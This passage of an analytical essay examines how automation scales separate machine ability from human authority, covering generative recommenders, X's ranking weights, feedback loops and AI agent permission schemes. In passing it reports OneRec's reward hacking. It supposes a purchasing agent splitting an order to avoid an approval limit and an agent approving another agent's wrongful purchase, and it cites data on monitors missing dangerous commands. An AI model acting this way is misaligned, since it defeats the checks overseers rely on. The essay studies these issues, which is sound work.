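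Deng and colleagues at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, replaced the cascade with a single model that takes a user's viewing history and generates the next five to ten videos, much as a language model generates the next words. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a later version, which represents each video by three codes and generates them one after another. Each code has 8,192 possible values, which gives about 550 billion sequences, far more than there are videos. The model can therefore generate a sequence that matches no video, a kind of mistake that a program picking from a list of options can't make. After the engineers began training the model with rewards, more than half of its sequences matched no video. Adding a reward for valid sequences raised the valid share to 95%.

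Other systems have followed. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the streaming service Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking steps with one model, and that the number of active users rose by 1.41%. *Quantized Inference for OneRec-V2* (2026) states that the generative approach "removes strict stage boundaries".

However, the new designs often still have separate stages. Gryphon-v2 generates candidates and then scores them in a separate module, which combines several predicted outcomes using fixed weights. Kuaishou also got its best results with separate stages. In its main app, OneRec alone roughly matched the old cascade on time spent in the app but received 2% fewer likes. When a second model chose among OneRec's candidates, time in the app rose by 0.54% and likes by 2.43%. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026),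 generative recommenders most often still serve as the retrieval step of a cascade.

The four stages still describe many current systems, at least for an engineer who can look inside. But a model that merges the stages completely leaves fewer ways to divide the work between person and software. A clerk who distrusts the software's choice of invoices to pay can still use its forecast of the bank balance and choose the invoices herself. If a single model turned invoices directly into payments, there would be no forecast to read, and the clerk could only accept or reject the result. A designer who wanted to automate the analysis and leave the decision to a person would have to build a different system.

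### Values set during training

X (2026) publishes the formula that ranks posts in its "For You" feed. A model predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking a post, replying to it or blocking its author. The post's score is then

score = sum of (weight × probability of the action).

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. To see how much the weights matter, suppose the system ranks two posts using only likes and replies, and a like has a weight of 1.

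| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply is worth 5 likes | Score if a reply is worth 27 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 0.5% | 0.125 | 0.235 |
| Complaint about parking | 4% | 1% | 0.090 | 0.310 |

The photo ranks first with the lower weight and the complaint with the higher one. The order reverses when a reply is worth 12 likes, although the model's predictions about the user haven't changed.

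The figure of 27 was real, at least in 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, trace it to a document that accompanied the platform's first code release. They audited the 2025 release, in which all 30 ranking weights default to 0.0 and the values X actually uses are missing. An outsider can therefore learn that X weighs replies against likes, but not how much weight it gives each.

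At least these weights are separate from the model, so someone at X can change them without retraining anything. A platform could also let its users set them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests a feed in which each user sets 19 weights between −1 and 1, to see more or fewer posts that express values such as achievement. A language model judges how strongly each post expresses each value, so the model still has some influence over what counts as achievement.

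Kuaishou's engineers found that hand-tuned weights were inaccurate and not personalized enough, so they trained a neural network to produce one overall score for each user and video. They still adjust how much likes, viewing time and other outcomes count, but these adjustments now affect how the network learns its score, which is then used as the reward for training the recommender, OneRec. An engineer who wants more comments has to change a weight, retrain the scoring network, train OneRec on the new scores and check the result.

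Choosing which examples a system learns from also involves value judgements. Deng and colleagues list several signs of a high-quality session for OneRec to learn from, including that the user watched at least five videos and that total viewing time passed a threshold. Someone who finds one useful video and closes the app meets neither criterion if the video is short. Choosing these criteria includes a judgement about what makes time on the app well spent, though many designers would call it data preparation.

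People who label data can influence decisions they never see, and not always in proportion to what they believed. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces were more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time, a rate none of them had decided on. When the network was trained on accurate labels with the same slight tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the tilt without enlarging it. When it was trained on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time. The noisier the labels, the more the network relied on the tilt to predict them.

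Labels can also come from another model. X's 2025 code contains filters that can be switched on to remove posts that Grok, its language model, has labelled as spam. Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of spam in the release, because the classification happens inside Grok.

Parasuraman and colleagues' principle covers these cases, since it assigns anything that weighs good and bad outcomes to the decision stage. But people made many of these choices weeks or months before the system ranked a particular post, so a profile of the running system doesn't show them.

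### The same approval step over a changed system

Suppose the building firm replaces the oldest-first rule with a model that it retrains every weekend on the payments the clerk approved. In March the model lists the oldest invoices first, but by June it starts with invoices from suppliers who offer a discount for early payment, because the clerk has rarely refused them. The list and the key look the same as before and the software is still at level 5, but nobody has asked the clerk whether the firm should pay these suppliers first.

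Paid verification on X shows how a policy can move from a written rule into a model. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Anyone could read those lines and see when they changed. In the 2025 release, the multipliers are gone or no longer run, and the ranking model takes the author's verification status as an input. Bekavac and Mayer could not determine whether verification raises or lowers a post's score. Retraining could change its effect without changing the code.

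Regular code releases would therefore not be enough to track such changes. PPC Land reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, promised in January 2026 to make monthly releases with notes for developers. The May release included a miniature trained model so that people could run the code, but they can't use it to see how the model behind the real feed has changed.

Some recommenders change almost continuously. Kuaishou trains OneRec on live data, while Yandex updates Gryphon-v2 from recent listening and refreshes its larger teacher model every day. This is a problem for any measure that needs a long record, such as the responsibility score, which assumes a stable system. The clerk refuses about three payments a month, so if a version of the software lasted only a week, the clerk would usually refuse one payment or none in that time.

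In the schemes' defence, a human assistant's habits can also change without a new job description. Level 5 still provides a useful guarantee that no payment leaves without the clerk's approval, whatever the model has learned, although agents that choose when to ask can weaken it. But a level can't show whether earlier checks are still relevant. A clerk who examined the list carefully in March and found it reliable had good reason to check less in April. That reason may no longer hold after the model changes, and the screen doesn't show this.

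### Predictions that change what they predict

Retraining can also create a feedback loop, because a system's earlier decisions affect the data it learns from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, when a recommender predicts that people will watch a video, it shows the video more prominently, so more people watch it. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when so many drivers take a road that was forecast to be clear that they jam it. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it has caused produces the same model.

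Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple version for watch time. With a small change of notation, it is

next prediction = *s* + *b* × current prediction

where *s* is the part of the watch time that doesn't depend on the model, such as the part due to the video's quality, and *b* is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Suppose *s* is 4 minutes, *b* is 0.5 and the first prediction is 4 minutes. After each retraining the prediction rises, to 6, 7 and then 7.5 minutes, and it settles at *s*/(1 − *b*), which is 8. The model is then perfectly accurate, because it predicts 8 minutes and people watch for 8 minutes. Half of that time is a result of the prediction, which a test of accuracy would not reveal.

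If *b* is greater than 1, the predictions in this example grow without limit. Hardt proves that engineers can still make the loop settle by adding a large enough penalty on large predictions during training. If *b* is the same for every video, the final ranking also orders the videos by quality, however strong the feedback.

The ranking can still go wrong if some videos benefit more from prominence than others. A second video with an *s* of 5 minutes and a *b* of 0.2 settles at 6.25 minutes, below the first video's 8, although its quality earns it more time. Both predictions are accurate, so there is no prediction error to make the system correct the order. More complicated systems may not settle at all. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions have strong effects, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute.

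The four-stage model describes a single pass from information to action. It can describe each round when a system repeats that process, but after the first round, some of the information results from the system's own earlier choices.

These choices can change users as well as data. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, and neither switch significantly changed which party people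 identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation for this asymmetry is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after turning it off. A user who returns to the chronological feed makes a real choice, but that feed now includes accounts the algorithm helped select. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram tested only switching the algorithm off and found no change in political attitudes. If this explanation is right, that result doesn't show that the algorithm never had an effect.

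Working with a system may also change the people who oversee it. In the next part of Glickman and Sharot's experiment, new participants judged each group of faces, saw the biased network's answer and could then revise their own. Before working with the network, they chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they chose "sad" in 56.3% of their first answers on average, and in 61.4% in the last block, even though they gave these answers before seeing the network's. Asking reviewers to decide before they see a machine's advice is a sensible safeguard, but it did not prevent the bias here because the network's answers on earlier cases had already influenced them. The bias did not grow when people worked with human partners in the same way, and an accurate AI improved their judgement.

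In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of cells, first with help from a biased AI and then alone. People who had read a warning about AI errors were less likely to adopt the bias. But in the last of the three experiments, people with AI support made more errors than people who had worked without it from the start.

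These tasks were short and their stakes were invented, and an experienced doctor might resist a bias that a student absorbs. But the ten-level scale treats the operator as an independent judge whose preferences stay fixed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a superior and subordinate need to check each other less as their interests become more congruent. If their interests match because the superior has gradually adopted the subordinate's preferences, the superior approves faster and refuses less often, and may feel more in control than before.

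### Work that people never did

A video service like Kuaishou couldn't run at level 1 of the ten-level scale, where the person does everything. Kuaishou receives more than 400,000 requests for videos every second, has to answer each in under half a second, and has billions of videos to choose from. A person who spent one second on each of a billion videos would need 32 years to answer one request.

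This fits poorly with the definition of automation that Douer and Meyer share with Parasuraman and colleagues, which refers to work that people did or could have done. Read generously, the definition might still hold for a single user, because X's 2025 code gathers about 1,700 posts for each timeline, and a person spending five seconds on each could judge them all in under two and a half hours. Newspaper editors and television schedulers have also long done the more general work of deciding what an audience sees.

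But an editor chooses one front page for a whole city, while Kuaishou's two main feeds choose videos separately for each of 400 million daily users. No employee ever had the authority to decide what each user would see next, so the company didn't take it from a worker. Some of it came from the users, who might otherwise have searched for videos or looked through the accounts they follow. A study that counted only replaced jobs would miss this change.

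It also affects what taking the decision back would mean. Human staff can't rank billions of videos, but a platform can replace a learned ranking with a simpler rule. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that doesn't use profiling, and a feed in date order would qualify. About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment were already using a date-order feed.

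Both of X's feeds would be near the top of the ten-level scale, because software selects every post and nobody approves it first. A user of the chronological feed can largely determine what appears by following and unfollowing accounts. On the algorithmic feed, those choices are only part of the evidence a model uses to predict what to show. The user therefore has more authority over the chronological feed, but both feeds get the same score because neither has replaced a person.

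### Applying the stages to training

People still choose a learned system's objective and training data, and decide whether to release it. A defender of the four-stage model could therefore apply it twice, once to the running system and once to the process that produced it. The table shows both applications for OneRec.

| Stage | In operation | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Software reads the user's viewing history | Engineers decide which sessions are good examples |
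| Information analysis | The model infers the user's interests | A network learns an overall score from likes, viewing time and other outcomes |
| Decision selection | The model picks the videos | Engineers adjust what counts towards the score and compare test results |
| Action implementation | The app shows the videos | The company releases the model to a share of its traffic |

Separate profiles for operation and training are an improvement. Decision selection is almost fully automated in operation but mostly manual in training. The training profile also points to who sets the goal and who can change it, two authority questions that the levels usually don't answer. Kuaishou's staff tested OneRec on 5% of traffic for a week before expanding it to about 25% of requests, so they could have kept the old cascade if the results had been poor.

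The repair is harder to apply when a system does something its developers didn't choose. Without filters on its output, OneRec showed users many more videos from what the company calls viral content farms, which mostly repackage other people's clips. The technical report doesn't trace this to particular examples, labels or weights. The engineers instead set a target share for these videos and reduced the videos' reward whenever the share went above it. Exposure to them fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app remained stable.

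Developers can therefore correct some behaviour without knowing what caused it. Kuaishou's developers had change authority over the reward and used it successfully, but first they had to notice the behaviour, decide that it was a problem, and find a way to identify the videos. If OneRec had begun to favour videos that left people anxious, Kuaishou might not have noticed from the figures it tracked, such as viewing time, likes and comments.

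Setting a reward also gives less control than the table suggests. One change to OneRec's training raised its reward, the predicted chance that people would view a video, by 5.61%, but time in the app rose by only 0.04%. The engineers attributed the gap to slight reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to represent. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) found a stronger case, in which two substitute rewards kept rising while the recommendations became less accurate. In Flemisch and colleagues' terms, the people who set a reward can have more authority than ability.

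Tracing the training data to its source doesn't always lead to a person who made the choice, either. OneRec first learned from videos that Kuaishou's old recommender had shown, so the old system's selections shaped the new system's examples. The engineers added rewards partly to overcome this limit. In the face experiment, an investigator who traced the network's bias to the labels would have found only a slight bias in them, much smaller than the one they produced in the network.

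Developers can still test what a trained model responds to, even if they can't say why. Bekavac and Mayer suggest giving X's ranking model matched posts and switching the author's verification status on and off. If the scores change, the model responds to verification, whichever training examples caused it to. X could run this test today, but outsiders can't, because the release doesn't contain the model. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request non-public data for studying systemic risks, although it doesn't specifically mention source code. Until they get such access, applying the stages to training will be much more useful to the company than to anyone trying to check it.

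Continuous training raises the same difficulty as letting trading programs adjust themselves in small steps. Managers may approve a recommender once, after a week of tests, and then let it update itself from live data. People would still choose the objective themselves, but any updates that took effect without anyone's approval would be at level 7 or higher.

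## Do newer scales for AI agents separate ability from authority?

An AI agent is, roughly, a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Many current agents consist of a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a company's ordering system. A coding agent told to fix a bug, for example, may read the relevant files, rewrite some of them, run the tests and try again if a test fails.

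One setting can determine whether an AI agent waits for approval before every command or works for an hour without stopping. Its abilities are the same either way, so describing them can't show how much authority the user has given it. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several new scales for agents, some of which try to separate ability from permission.

Researchers don't agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from two companies. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires a language model that directs its own processes and controls how it does a task. The building firm's original software, which sent the payments that the clerk picked, might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

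Lassiter and Bent's compendium sorts tests of agents under five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. Autonomy is the closest to authority, but they define it as a capacity to operate without outside guidance, which an agent can have with or without permission to use it. They also describe a study in which people hesitated to give agents instructions because they didn't know how far the agents would go.

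### Levels borrowed from cars

Many agent scales follow SAE J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers' standard for driving automation. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car assists with one function, and at level 2 it combines several, while the driver stays engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under certain conditions, and at level 5 it never needs one.

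These levels combine what the car can do with what the driver must do. This causes little confusion about who sets the goal, because even at level 5 the passenger normally picks the destination. An agent's user may make a much vaguer request, such as "sort out our timber supply", and leave the agent to decide part of the goal.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to agents in general. The principal in its scale is whoever directs the agent, usually a person or group.

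| Level | What the agent can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 | Only what the principal dictates | Dictates every action |
| A.1 | One automated task | Directly oversees everything else |
| A.2 | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control |
| A.3 | Most tasks | Provides input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the agent in other circumstances |
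| A.5 | All tasks | Nothing |

"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" rates an agent's autonomy separately from how much it can affect its environment, how complex its goals are and how many kinds of task it can do. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, rates 3 out of 5 for autonomy but only 1 out of 5 for impact, because it can't affect anything outside the game.

The autonomy rating still mixes ability with authority. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools, both rate A.3, but for different reasons. AlphaGo gets the rating because it plays without oversight while people start and end the games and handle technical problems. Claude gets it because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, an ability it would keep even if an employer insisted on approving every action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that an agent's profile can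 change with its deployment, so they might lower Claude's rating under such an employer. But their levels describe what a system "can" do, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether to lower it.

Their scale for goals nearly addresses the question of who set the goal, which also concerns authority. Its highest level is for agents that can generate their own goals and interpret vague objectives, but it rates this ability regardless of whether anyone asked the agent to use it.

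### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. To illustrate this, they keep an agent's model, tools and computer the same at all five levels and give it the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

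| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent helps with searches, summaries and code |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes, and asks the user for direction |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when something blocks it or an action needs approval |
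| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

Only the user's role differs between these levels, so this scale separates ability from involvement much better than the driving levels do. Unlike the ten-level scale, it also covers whether a person can redirect the machine during a task. A level 2 user can edit the agent's work or take it over, while a level 3 user may only be able to pause the agent and request changes.

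A user who is more involved in an agent's work does not necessarily have more authority over it. A user who spends a day writing a detailed purchasing policy and then approves only the largest orders is at level 4. A user who works alongside an agent all week, applying a policy that head office wrote, is at level 2. The first user has decided more, even though the scale assigns that user's agent more autonomy.

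Feng and colleagues suggest that outside bodies could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent operates. Developers would have to renew a certificate if they changed the agent's tools or environment. To find the level, a tester would first run the agent alone and rate it level 5 if it succeeded often enough. If it didn't, the tester would add human approvals, then human advice, and so on until the agent did.

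This test would make the rating depend on ability again. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks alone and 85% with approvals. It would be at level 5 if the pass mark were 60% but at level 4 if it were 80%, even though the user has the same controls in both cases. The test would detect some design choices, since an agent that must wait for approval can't finish alone, but whoever sets the pass mark would also influence the level.

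### Permission rated apart from capability

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil propose rating what an agent is able to do, from C1 to C5, separately from what an organisation allows it to do, from A1 to A5.

| Level | Able to do (C) | Allowed to do (A) | People's part at the allowed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result | Small tasks when someone calls it | Do the work, using the agent as a tool |
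| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Advise only | Instruct the agent, decide and act |
| 3 | Plan and complete a defined task | Act, if people approve or can reverse or limit the effects | Supervise |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within limits, even irreversibly | Set goals and limits |
| 5 | Run whole operations and adapt | Run operations under a policy | Set the policy |

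Reviewers assess capability first, which sets the highest permission they may consider. They then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues apply this to two systems the company uses. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan the whole repair by itself, which is C4, but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 but may only advise, which is A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

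This is the clearest separation of the three. It lets a company record that an agent is able to do something but isn't permitted to. The cap on permission also resembles the requirement that authority should not exceed ability, which is half of Flemisch and colleagues' rule.

The cap works less well as a description of what organisations do. The program that pays the oldest invoices first can't reason, so it would probably be at C1 and limited to A1. Yet a firm might sensibly let it pay small bills without approval. Zheng and colleagues accept in principle that a less capable system may get more freedom within a narrow scope, but their cap leaves little room for this. Feng and colleagues explicitly allow a weaker agent to work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

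### One purchasing agent on every scale

Suppose the building firm installs an agent that buys materials. A site manager enters what the site needs, and the agent compares suppliers, chooses products and places orders. It needs the manager's approval for any order above €5,000. It places smaller orders without approval and then tells the manager, who can cancel them free of charge for a day.

Later the finance director raises the limit to €50,000, more than the firm ever spends on one order. Suppliers cut the materials for larger orders to size, so they don't accept cancellations of those orders. The table shows one reasonable set of ratings before and after the change.

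| Scale | Limit of €5,000 | Limit of €50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-level scale | 5 for large orders, 7 for small ones | 7 for all orders |
| User's role | 4 (approver) | 4 (approver) |
| Adapted driving levels | A.3 | A.4 |
| Capability | C4 | C4 |
| Permission | A3 | A4 |

The schemes largely agree about the first arrangement, in which the agent does most of the work and a person approves the important purchases, but they disagree about the second. In the second, the site manager is still formally an approver and may still have to supply a password occasionally, but no order will ever need approval. The permission level shows this loss of authority best because it accounts for whether the firm can reverse an order.

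None of the ratings shows that the finance director made the change, or that the site manager couldn't have prevented it. Zheng and colleagues come closest, because a company review sets their levels and can later change them, but the level itself doesn't show who has that power. The ratings also leave out the agent's goal, so every rating in the table would stay the same if head office told the agent to favour a supplier that pays the firm a rebate.

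### When an agent delegates to another agent

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. Their scale can therefore apply to groups of agents, but an "approver" may not be a person.

Suppose the site manager asks only for timber prices, but the purchasing agent wrongly tells a separate ordering agent to buy 200 boards. The ordering agent is at level 4, so it asks its user, the purchasing agent, to approve the purchase. The purchasing agent approves, and the firm now owns 200 boards without any person approving the purchase.

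Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the main agent delegates a task, the second agent receives the instruction as if the user had written it, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs an automated check when the main agent delegates, while the task is still recognisable as that agent's choice.

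Zheng and colleagues instead rate the whole group. Each component of their data-repair system is only at C3, but the group reaches C4 because together the components can break a goal into parts and complete it. A single rating for the group would also show that no person approved the timber order. But this kind of rating requires someone who can see the whole group. If the firm rents the ordering agent from another company, that company may know only that its customer approved the purchase.

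### What people approve and when they step in

In practice, Claude Code users have approved nearly all of the agent's requests to act. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the agent originally asked, by default, before it changed any file or ran any command, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

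Most commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test how carefully people check, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. That share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. Still, the fall during a session suggests that frequent requests reduce the attention people give to each approval.

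Users were much more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. A plan lets a person change what the agent will do, while a single command may be hard to judge without knowing what comes next.

People can also intervene without a formal approval step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
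|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. If we counted only approvals, experienced users would seem to be giving up control, but they also interrupt Claude more often. Many of them have moved from approving actions to interrupting them, or in Baum and Laux's terms, from a gate to a switch.

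However, an interruption isn't always a correction. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The interruption rate covers all sessions, so it doesn't show how often people interrupt in sessions where they have stopped approving actions. A person has to be watching to interrupt at the right moment, and the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

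Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring who decides. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attributed them to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

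In these sessions, people mostly decided what to do, and Claude did most of the work. The classifier also rated users' expertise, partly by how precisely they gave directions. An instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice, so people who give clearer directions can also hand over more of the work. But these percentages give every decision equal weight, and a decision about how to store customers' passwords could matter more than ten decisions about page layout.

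Anthropic (2026) also measures autonomy separately from automation in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French automates the task but leaves Claude few decisions. Businesses that connected their own software to Claude automated about three-quarters of their requests. People using the consumer app automated less than half of theirs but gave Claude more autonomy on average, about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

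The company that makes an agent can also change the level. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews actions in place of the user, the default for individual and team subscribers. Users who had chosen their own setting kept it, and administrators could set a different default for their organisation or disable the mode. For users who had never chosen a setting, new sessions moved from about level 5 to level 7. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant permission requests don't make people behave safely, but points out that the new check would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

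### Agents that choose when to ask

Before August, Claude Code's default settings determined when it had to ask for permission. Agents also stop to ask questions that no rule requires. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation.

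On the ten-level scale, a computer has discretion over communication only at level 9, where it decides whether to tell the person what it has already done. An agent that decides whether to ask beforehand has more power, because it determines whether the person gets a choice. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) places this ability at level 3 of another scale based on the driving levels. One example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.

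Suppose the purchasing agent may now use its own judgement about when to consult the site manager. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance that the manager would reject an order, *L* the cost of an unwanted order and *c* the cost of interrupting the manager. Asking is worthwhile when

*q* > *c* / *L*.

If an interruption costs €20 and an unwanted order costs €800, the agent should ask whenever the chance that the manager would reject the order is above 2.5%. If the manager would reject 10% of a certain kind of order but the agent estimates 2%, the agent never asks. Over 100 such orders, the firm loses €8,000 on ten unwanted purchases, whereas asking every time would have cost €2,000. The manager still has the right to refuse any order the agent brings up, but can't use that right here because the agent misjudges the manager's preferences and never brings these orders up.

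The agent is at level 5 when it asks and level 7 when it doesn't, so it effectively chooses its own level for each order. That gives it a small part of the change authority. The developer also has a part, because training influences when an agent asks. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and another company could train its agent to interrupt people less. Feng and colleagues list two related open problems: when an agent should consult the user at level 3, and how it can recognise which actions need approval at level 4.

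A fixed limit is more predictable, but an agent can get around it without intending to avoid supervision. If the purchasing agent must ask before spending more than €5,000, it might split a €9,000 purchase between two suppliers because each has half the stock. Neither order would need approval, although the manager would have wanted to see the total.

Mirsky also argues that agents should sometimes refuse instructions, as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner in front of a car. At level 3, such an agent could take control from a person for a limited time. The HAVEit cars could do this in an emergency, but their drivers kept the right to take control back. An agent that could also stop the person from taking control back would have authority over that person, but a level based on its usual independence wouldn't show this.

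The firm can check an agent's judgement about when to ask. The manager would have to review a random sample of the orders the agent placed without asking, rather than the questions it asked, and mark the orders they would have refused.
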